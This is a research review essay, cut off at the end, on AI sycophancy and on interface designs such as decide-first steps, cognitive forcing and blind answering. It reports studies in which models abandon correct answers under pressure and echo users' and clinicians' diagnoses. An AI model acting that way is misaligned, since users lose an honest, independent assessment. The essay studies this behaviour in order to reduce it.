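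Copying can't explain everything, because models also become less responsive to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates messages that only apply pressure ("Are you sure?") from messages that contain a relevant reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure lowered the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 33 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model corrected its errors after seeing the evidence by about 50 points. When the researchers trained four models for both abilities at once on four datasets, the two abilities still failed to improve together in seven of the 16 model-dataset combinations.

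Recent commercial models show the same trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. A model can therefore get a low sycophancy score because it rarely adopts suggestions from any source.

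In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's false claims about as often as before. This suggests that, at least on factual questions, they did so mainly because they gave the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, rather than to please the user.

Having the model commit to a position before it reads an objection may avoid most of the trade-off. Decide-first interfaces require roughly the same of people. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had Google's Gemini models write a private list of their main claims, the checks behind each one and their confidence in it. When the user objected, the model consulted the list, kept what it had verified, asked for details if the complaint was vague, and investigated the rest. Bui tested five models,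 each on 15 sound reports or calculations with a mistaken complaint and five flawed ones with a valid correction.

| When the model wrote its list | Sound drafts it spoiled | Flawed drafts it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The early list saved 32 sound drafts. A list written after the complaint, with the same rule for using it, saved seven, so the timing accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gain. Bui also tried increasingly insistent prompts telling the models to stand firm, but these reduced mistaken reversals only by making the models reject more valid hints.

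This is the closest thing to a test of blind answering on late-2026 models. The result is encouraging, but it isn't a replication of the dispute study, because the model records its own work before a complaint arrives, whereas a blind first pass hides an opinion that was in the message from the start. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, with simulated users whose complaints were mostly bare objections. The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had little to gain on the reports, where it spoiled none of its 15 sound drafts without a list and one draft with a list. But in a separate review of software patches, writing the list first cut Argon's mistaken reversals from 8.9% to zero.

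*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how often a model caves in rather than corrects an error also depends on how much it may write before it answers. With room to reason, even an uninformative challenge can lead a model to find its own mistake. The dispute study and Parikh's survey both required one-word answers, so their figures may not apply to ordinary chats, where the model explains itself at length.

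### What the user's opinion is worth

A blind answer is a fair starting point, but it shouldn't automatically be the last word. Suppose the blind copy gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%. The user, who is right 80% of the time on questions like this, says B. If A is correct, there is a 20% chance that she would say B, and if B is correct, an 80% chance. Provided that her errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

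P(A | user says B) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

A is no longer the more likely answer, so a system that insisted on its blind answer would be making a mistake. If the user were right only 60% of the time, A would still be more likely, at 61%. B becomes more likely once her reliability passes 70%, the blind copy's confidence in A.

The result of this sum depends heavily on the user's opinion being independent of the model's. If both relied on the same misleading article, her agreement or disagreement counts for less. If she is repeating what the model told her yesterday, her opinion adds nothing and A should stay at 70%. In the disputes, the user's position is no evidence either, because each party would claim to be in the right whatever the facts. Hiding the labels there loses no information, which makes disputes an ideal case for blinding. The manager, however,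 has dealt with her supplier for years, and her inclination to leave may reflect things she didn't put in the message.

Ideally, the system would answer before seeing the user's opinion, then read that opinion and adjust by the right amount. Small models are poor at the last step. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven small models, which agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Frontier models show at least some sensitivity to a source's reliability, since those tested in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better.

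*BASIL* (2025) describes a way to check the size of the adjustment. The researchers ask a model for its probabilities before and after it sees the new information, then compare the later probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own starting estimates. This tests whether the model's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. A deployed system would most need to know how often the manager is right about suppliers, which this method doesn't show and nobody has measured. It is simpler to show her the blind answer and ask what she knows that the message left out. If she replies that the supplier has also been sending damaged boxes, the model can weigh that fact directly instead of guessing how far to trust her.

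### What a test without users leaves out

The dispute study gave the models both parties' accounts. Real users usually give only one, and they choose which facts to include, as the manager did with her late deliveries. To measure how much that choice biases a blind answer, researchers would need messages people wrote about their own affairs and some record of what they left out.

A fairer answer also doesn't guarantee a better decision, because people might not accept it, and a test on models alone can't show whether they would. They may be most inclined to reject the blind answer when it contradicts them, which is when it could help. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, people did much better with examples chosen independently of their guesses. That offers some hope, but they received evidence to reason from rather than a verdict to accept or reject. How users rate a less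 agreeable assistant is a separate question.

Most of these tests also stop after one or two turns. A user who dislikes the blind verdict can argue with it, add a detail that favours her side, or open a new chat and describe the problem differently. She can keep going until the assistant agrees, and each answer along the way might still pass a test for sycophancy.

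## Experiments with cognitive forcing functions

Cognitive forcing functions affect the person reading the model's answer, whereas hiding the user's opinion changes the answer itself. Testing forcing functions therefore requires experiments with people. Much of this research builds on the 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations.

### Carbohydrates on a plate

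The study had 199 paid workers from an online platform look at photographs of meals and make two choices about each. First they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. Then they chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about the same length. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

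The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in them. The explanation beside each suggestion listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. If rice was missing from the list, for example, anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see what had gone wrong.

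Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation only after the participant clicked a button, recorded their own answer or waited 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
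| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

For the choice of ingredient alone, forcing lowered overreliance by 16 percentage points (0.36 SD) and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI got 49% of those questions right, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. For the complete answer, which included both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

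Forcing made no measurable difference to accuracy over all the questions. The averages suggest that gains when the AI was wrong offset losses when it was right. The simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. To produce the overall averages, people must have found the right ingredient on those questions about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing designs, a difference that lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. On the remaining questions, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points, which added about 5 points overall. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they fit the trade-off between overreliance and underreliance. Both groups would have found the right ingredient more often by accepting every suggestion.

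The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The experiment therefore can't establish that an empty 30-second wait works as well as making people decide first. If it did, that would suggest haste is the main problem.

The experiment provides weaker evidence than the summary suggests for a second, often cited finding, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off between ratings and performance is mainly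 correlational. People who disliked or distrusted the system did better when the AI was wrong, but that would also happen if some people distrust AI, reject more of its suggestions and rate it lower, whatever the interface.

### Need for cognition and fairness

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues included four questions from the standard scale and split the participants at the median score. They suspected that an interface that demands more thought would mostly help people who like thinking.

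The results partly support this. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of complete answers that were right from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell significantly in the high group, from 77% to 57%, but the fall in the low group, from 50% to 37%, was not significant.

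This matters for fairness because the high group was already ahead. Its members made both choices correctly on 44% of all questions, compared with 23% for the low group. If a public health service added a decide-first step to an AI tool that helps patients choose between treatments, the average quality of decisions might improve while the patients who were struggling most gained little. Public health researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality.

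Still, the experiment is only suggestive on this point, because the researchers tested the high and low groups separately, and a significant result in one but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. On the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts (21 points for the high group and 17 for the low group). The low group's smaller overreliance doesn't show better judgment either, because when the AI was wrong, its members more often picked some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time with ordinary explanations, against 16% in the high group).

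People high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and were less willing to use them often, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. Yet members of the high group who saw ordinary explanations followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time, so they too seemed to need a push. Buçinca and colleagues reasonably suggest that stricter designs could help people low in need for cognition without putting them off, but their experiment didn't test this.

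### Leaving out part of the explanation

Sander de Jong and colleagues tried a less intrusive method in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They left out part of the AI's explanation, hoping people would engage with the problem to fill the gap.

In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network whose links have different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

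Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the gaps made people think harder, the extra thought didn't make up for the missing information. The result better fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since a complete explanation usually makes a wrong answer easier to spot. Withholding steps might still help people learn, but showing this would require a later test without AI.

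The meal experiment doesn't contradict this, although people with ordinary explanations did very badly there when the AI was wrong. Its reported comparisons had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations helped or hurt. De Jong and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. The unequal benefit may therefore come with any help that people have to study, not only with forcing.

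### Questions about an AI's plan

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong options. People often want a whole document from an assistant, and many assistants now list their planned steps before writing it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans.

In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback to the AI. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error,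 or if it raised no false alarm when there wasn't one. They compared four versions of the forcing step:

- **Assumptions** had people pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had taken for granted there, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- **WhatIf** had people pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both** put the Assumptions questions first and the WhatIf questions after them.
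- **None**, the control version, had only a "Proceed" button.

Separate interviews with 12 people show how the first version can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The Assumptions question prompted this person to revisit a step in the plan, which turned out to rely on information that wasn't in the source material.

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the Assumptions group had the lowest overreliance rate and the WhatIf group had the highest. Only the difference between those two was significant, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Since the WhatIf group overrelied more than people who just clicked "Proceed", part of the gap may come from WhatIf increasing overreliance. Feedback accuracy was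 also significantly higher for Assumptions than for WhatIf, with no other clear differences.

These tests treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people. To correct for this, the researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant their own baseline and adjusts for the task and personal traits. As printed, its results contradict the headline finding. Users of Assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

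The appendix defines the outcome as 1 for accurate feedback and 0 otherwise, yet the model ranks the four versions in exactly the opposite order to the raw figures. Tasks with planted errors also have lower accuracy in the raw figures but higher accuracy in the model. In places, the accompanying text describes the odds ratios as odds of making a mistake. The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome is coded backwards, although Ghosh and colleagues don't say so.

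| Forcing step | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| WhatIf | 58% | 42% |

If the coding is backwards, Assumptions multiplies the odds of accurate feedback by about 2.2, and the headline has better support than the simple comparisons gave it. If the printed version is right, Assumptions made people's feedback less accurate than having no forcing step. Reversing the numbers doesn't resolve everything. Further comparisons give *p* = 0.33 for Assumptions against None but *p* = 0.06 for Assumptions against Both, even though Both is closer to Assumptions in the table. The raw figures are a fair reason to prefer Assumptions to WhatIf, but whether Assumptions beats no questions will stay unclear until someone reanalyses the data.

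The control group also had to rate the work, click "Proceed" and rate it again, so its members had to commit to a judgment and then reconsider it. People using an ordinary AI assistant don't have to do this, so the comparison could understate how much the questions would help them.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a mismatch between what people liked and what worked, saying that users found WhatIf more helpful, but the difference in ratings between WhatIf and Assumptions wasn't significant. In the interviews, six people preferred Assumptions overall and four preferred WhatIf. The combined version is a better example of a mismatch. People rated it significantly more helpful than either set of questions alone, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance, and they found it more mentally demanding than Assumptions.

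People sometimes do more than a forcing step requires. The Assumptions version required an answer about only one step of each plan, but on average people answered about several. However, they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, an incentive that someone checking an AI draft at work would not have.

### Where forcing has failed

A careful person could find the mistakes in these experiments, such as an ingredient missing from a list or a step missing from a plan. Bias in an AI's recommendations can be harder to see. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people received biased AI recommendations when judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

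A likely reason is that a biased recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. If an AI rates one group of patients as slightly more dangerous than they are, the pattern shows up only across many patients, and a person who pauses over one file has nothing to compare it with. The manager could have the same trouble if her assistant tended to favour large suppliers, because thinking longer about one sensible-looking recommendation wouldn't reveal the tendency.

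Forcing functions may also worsen automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have found this effect, and links it to "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they start to dismiss them unread. Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting such fatigue. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the meal experiment and about an hour on the planning experiment. Someone whose assistant requires a written opinion before every answer would face that requirement hundreds of times a month, and could soon learn to type anything to get past it.

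### Interrupting only some decisions

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues suggested that a system should interrupt people less often, using its most effective forcing designs only on the small share of decisions where they were likely to help.

Pushing back only on doubtful cases could increase the number of correct decisions. In the earlier example of an AI that is right on 80 of 100 decisions, pushback on every decision caught six more of the 20 wrong answers but lost six more of the 80 right ones. If the system instead flags 30 doubtful cases, which include 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, pushback on those cases alone catches 4.5 more wrong answers on average and loses about 1.1 right ones. The person makes about 3.4 more correct decisions and is interrupted 30 times instead of 100. If the flags were random, the gains and losses would cancel out again, so the improvement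 depends entirely on how well the system identifies the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

A system can use the user's behaviour, as well as the AI's uncertainty, to decide when to intervene. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a Harvard system that asks probing questions to gauge how much a user relies on the AI and adjusts its interventions accordingly.

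*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test among these studies. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. For each decision in this study, the software chose one of four kinds of help, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation with no recommendation, and help that appeared only on request. It took into account how certain the AI was, an estimate of what the person knew, and the person's need for cognition.

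To collect training data, the researchers had 142 people make a series of decisions about prescribing exercise, with the kind of help chosen at random each time. They then used a method called Q-learning to estimate the long-run value of giving help *a* in situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The maximum is over the kinds of help *a*′ available next. An action's value depends on both its immediate result and what it leads to, so the software can give less help now if that should improve later decisions. The researchers trained one version with rewards for accurate decisions, another with rewards for correct answers on later questions without AI, and others with a combination of the two.

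In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made significantly more accurate decisions with the version trained for accuracy than with any other kind of support, including recommendations with explanations every time and help chosen at random. They also achieved complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people with AI help had done worse than the AI alone. Two earlier adaptive systems, which only decided whether to offer AI support, also produced complementarity.

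Learning was harder to improve. The version trained for learning beat the version trained for accuracy only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first of the two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues think the software had too few good options, because only one kind of help they knew of, an explanation without a recommendation, had been shown to aid learning.

The training data also showed a weakness of help on request. People low in need for cognition rarely asked for it, while people high in it asked more than twice as often. The click-to-see design from the meal experiment may therefore give people high in need for cognition a moment to think before they see the AI's advice, but leave people low in it mostly without advice, which is a poor outcome when the AI is usually right. If a designer averaged the two groups' results, the design could look modestly successful.

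These results are the best reason so far to expect that forcing can improve decisions overall and not just reduce overreliance, but they would be hard to extend to a general chat assistant. The exercise task had right answers, so the researchers could score every decision and train on the scores. An assistant that advises the manager about her supplier rarely gets feedback on whether its advice was good, and may have no reliable estimate of its own uncertainty. It would have to guess when to interrupt her, and would be least likely to flag the mistakes it was most confident about.

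## Experiments on whether the person or the AI answers first

A designer who can't tell when to interrupt a user can still choose whether the user or the AI answers first, without estimating how likely the AI is to be wrong. If the user sees the AI's answer first, she may anchor on it, keeping her own judgment too close to it. If she answers first, she can compare her view with the AI's, but she may cling to her own because she has committed to it. Answering first can also take longer, and a model that reads her answer may anchor on it.

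The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues was too small to distinguish the effect of having people decide first from the effects of the other forcing designs. Later studies directly tested whether it matters who answers first, several of them with professionals.

### Anchoring and commitment

An AI's answer can strongly influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

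Experts don't always defer this much. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes radiologists who reviewed breast scans that either an AI or a colleague had already read. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The researchers hid the first reader's identity in about half the cases, so the difference may partly be because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot.

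Answering first doesn't protect people much if they were mostly guessing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered a question and then received advice from a language model. Without feedback on the advice, they changed their minds 89% of the time in an experiment where they had low confidence in their answers, and 44% of the time in one where they had high confidence. Even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded unconfident people 61% of the time. That rate fell to about chance (21%) only when people were very confident and feedback had shown them that the model was unhelpful. So a manager who writes down a hunch about a supplier may drop it as soon as the AI disagrees, even if the AI is wrong.

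### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and put a red flag beside any that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start. The other eight had to record provisional answers before they could reveal the AI's information, and could then revise their answers.

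The radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were right on 91% of findings, those who answered first were right on 90%, and the AI alone was right on 94%. These figures are a weak measure of skill because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have been right on 93%.

The flags are more informative. An X-ray finding that the AI scores at 59% should be much like one that it scores at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI first identified 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. They had answered without seeing any flags and rarely changed their minds, so most of their 15-point jump must come from differences between the X-rays. The remaining 13 points of the 28-point jump are a reasonable estimate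 of how much the flags influenced the group that saw them first.

This pull was mostly confined to less serious findings. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the flag first marked the finding as present 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when errors would do more harm.

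Committing to an answer first also had a large effect. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Many spent very little time on the AI's output. Asking them to answer first mostly prevented the AI from influencing their decisions, which is useful only when the AI is wrong. On the findings that experts usually agree about, the AI-first group was more accurate than the group that answered first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the 2-point gain matters far more than the 4-point loss, although in such a small study both differences could be due to chance.

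When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's advice first wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the AI-first group was considering the advice more seriously. It's also possible that the AI had made them doubt sound judgments.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so answering first did not measurably slow people down. But it felt slower to the radiologists who did it, who rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 from the others.

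### Doctors and an AI that copied them

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt, analysed the case first for 27 doctors. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. For both groups, the AI could also produce a table that showed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis.

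| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did clearly better with AI than without it in either order, but the 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most for patients, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests.

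Answering first had no measurable benefit and took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though the time difference could again be chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. However, all six were from the group that answered first, and excluding people from only one group makes the comparison less fair.

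The doctors were much more willing than the radiologists to change their minds. After they saw the AI's analysis, the scores of those who had answered first, which covered the final diagnosis and next steps, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The radiologists had seen only a flag and a percentage, while the doctors got written criticism of each diagnosis and had to either revise their answers or explicitly keep them. People may be less likely to cling to an early answer when the system gives them reasons to reconsider it, but neither study tested this.

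The AI in the trial could read the doctors' answers, a weakness relevant to every decide-first design. Its prompt included an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 AI analyses, half of which the AI had written without seeing a doctor's answers. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Next steps overlapped completely 52% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers decided on this check after reading the transcripts, and the sample covered only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss. Christian and Mazor similarly found that instructing models to disregard information did not make them impartial in disputes.

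Many doctors who answered first therefore got a second opinion that their own answers had influenced. The trial can't show how they would have done with an AI that hadn't seen those answers, so it is poor evidence against having people answer first.

A user's reasoning still sways some newer models, but less than older ones. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's reasoning, and told the models to do their own analysis in both conditions. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in theirs. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points when the model answered without reasoning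 first, and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

Giving the models a clinician's list that contained the correct diagnosis made them 20.4 points more likely to include it in their own, though some of this increase was repetition. Hiding a good clinician's view from the model therefore makes the model's list worse, but not necessarily the final decision, since the clinician still has her own list.

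Combining the decide-first step with a blind first pass would keep the doctor's and the AI's answers independent, and would take the doctor no more time than the decide-first version of the trial did. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) suggests the combination as a safeguard, but only as a hypothesis.

### Ten minutes or thirty

A doctor can compare a short diagnosis with the AI's fairly quickly, but the order may matter more when someone has to read several sources, weigh them and write an argument. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 393 people. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. They had seven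 documents that differed in relevance, reliability and the side they supported, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

The researchers gave participants either 10 or 30 minutes. In pilot tests, people without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes. Some participants had no AI. Others could use a GPT-4o chatbot, which had access to all seven documents, for the first third of their time, the final third, or all of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgment of a source's reliability, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory for a recall score out of seven.

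| AI access | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who began alone did better. The paper's abstract states that access from the start "impaired" performance when time was sufficient, but no individual difference between essay scores at 30 minutes was significant. There is stronger evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available (*p* < 0.001). An extra 20 minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for those with none, but only 1.2 for those with continuous access and 0.7 for those with early access.

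The comparison between early and late access is the cleanest test of order, since both groups had the AI for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest. People with early access and 30 minutes had 20 minutes to improve on what the chatbot had told them, but they wrote only 0.28 more arguments that were absent from its answers than people with early access and 10 minutes. The longer time limit added 1.80 such arguments for people with late access and 2.10 for those without AI. Many people with early access had used the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents. This may have fixed their idea of what mattered, even though it seems a sensible way to start.

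At 10 minutes, recall did not differ significantly by AI access. At 30 minutes, people with continuous access remembered significantly less than people without AI. People with late access fell in between and did not differ significantly from those without AI. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied with access, so an assistant couldn't rely on users to notice that they had asked for help too early.

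Late access didn't improve essay scores compared with having no AI (at 30 minutes the scores were almost identical), but it did make the essays more balanced. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. This was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without AI, a significant difference, even though both groups made about the same number of arguments. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 became less one-sided while using the chatbot. Eight of these had written only arguments against the offer and then added an average of about two in favour, so forming their own view first didn't stop them from adding the other side.

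The experiment did not make people commit to a decision before using the AI, so late access only approximates a decide-first step. People in the 10-minute late-access group had little more than three minutes with the chatbot at the end, and 38% reported little or no use of it. A designer could partly avoid this by asking people for a one-line view instead of making them work alone for two-thirds of their time, but that may not produce the same benefits.

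### Teams and logic puzzles

A team can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to master's students, some working alone and others in teams of four. A simulated AI was right on 13 of the puzzles (68%). Everyone first spent a minute answering each puzzle privately. People working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. "AI-first" teams also saw the AI's answer then and discussed it for two minutes, while "group-first" teams discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer and then had one more minute with the AI's advice.

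| | Private answers, combined | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 58% | 79% |
| Group-first teams | 50% | 75% |
| Individuals with AI | – | 69% |

Natali and colleagues prefer the AI-first order for teams and suggest that an early group decision may lead people to dismiss the AI. The group-first teams relied on the AI less, following fewer of its wrong answers but rejecting more of its right ones. However, the 4-point gap in final scores is less than one puzzle per team. The group-first teams also started with lower scores, improved slightly more and had half as long with the AI's advice. The text mentions six teams and the statistics imply seven, but either number is too small to show which order is better.

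Individuals who answered privately before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate than the AI alone. Teams scored higher than the AI, though not significantly. Discussion may give people a reason to examine both their own answers and the AI's, whereas someone working alone can simply replace their answer with the AI's. Answering privately first still matters in a team because it gives each member something to contribute before the AI or a confident colleague steers the discussion.

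### When answering first is worth the time

The best order seems to depend on whether the person or the AI would do better alone. In the studies of radiologists, doctors and puzzle-solvers, the AI was more accurate than the people, and people scored slightly higher when they saw its answer first. In the essay experiment, people with 30 minutes wrote better essays without AI than with continuous access, and they scored higher when they started alone. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern would fit a tendency to stay close to whatever one encounters first. It also implies that having people decide before they see the AI's answer will improve accuracy less as models get better, except where the person knows something the model doesn't.

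Whether the person should answer first depends on how much time she has, because people need enough time to form a view worth keeping. In the essay experiment, people with late access to the AI scored 1.63 points lower than those with continuous access when they had 10 minutes. They scored 1.06 points higher when they had 30 minutes, though that advantage was not significant by itself. If the difference changed steadily in between, the two groups would score the same at about 22 minutes, close to the 20 that people took when they had no limit. This estimate rests on only two points, but it suggests that an AI should ask for the user's view first only when she has about as much time as she would need to do the task unaided.

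The manager meets that condition if she has a week to decide about her supplier, and she knows the firm better than the model does. In that case, she should write down her decision and reasons before she consults a model that hasn't seen them. If she has ten minutes before a call with the supplier, she should probably start with the AI. This advice doesn't account for what she might learn by trying first. Experiments in which pupils attempt problems before getting help measure that more directly.

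## Experiments that put alternatives in front of the user

When a person answers before the AI does, she has at most two answers to compare, her own and the AI's, and both may be wrong. Forced alternatives give her more to consider. Designers can show a rival answer beside the AI's, set out the evidence for and against every option without recommending one, or require the user to write an alternative.

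### Three screens

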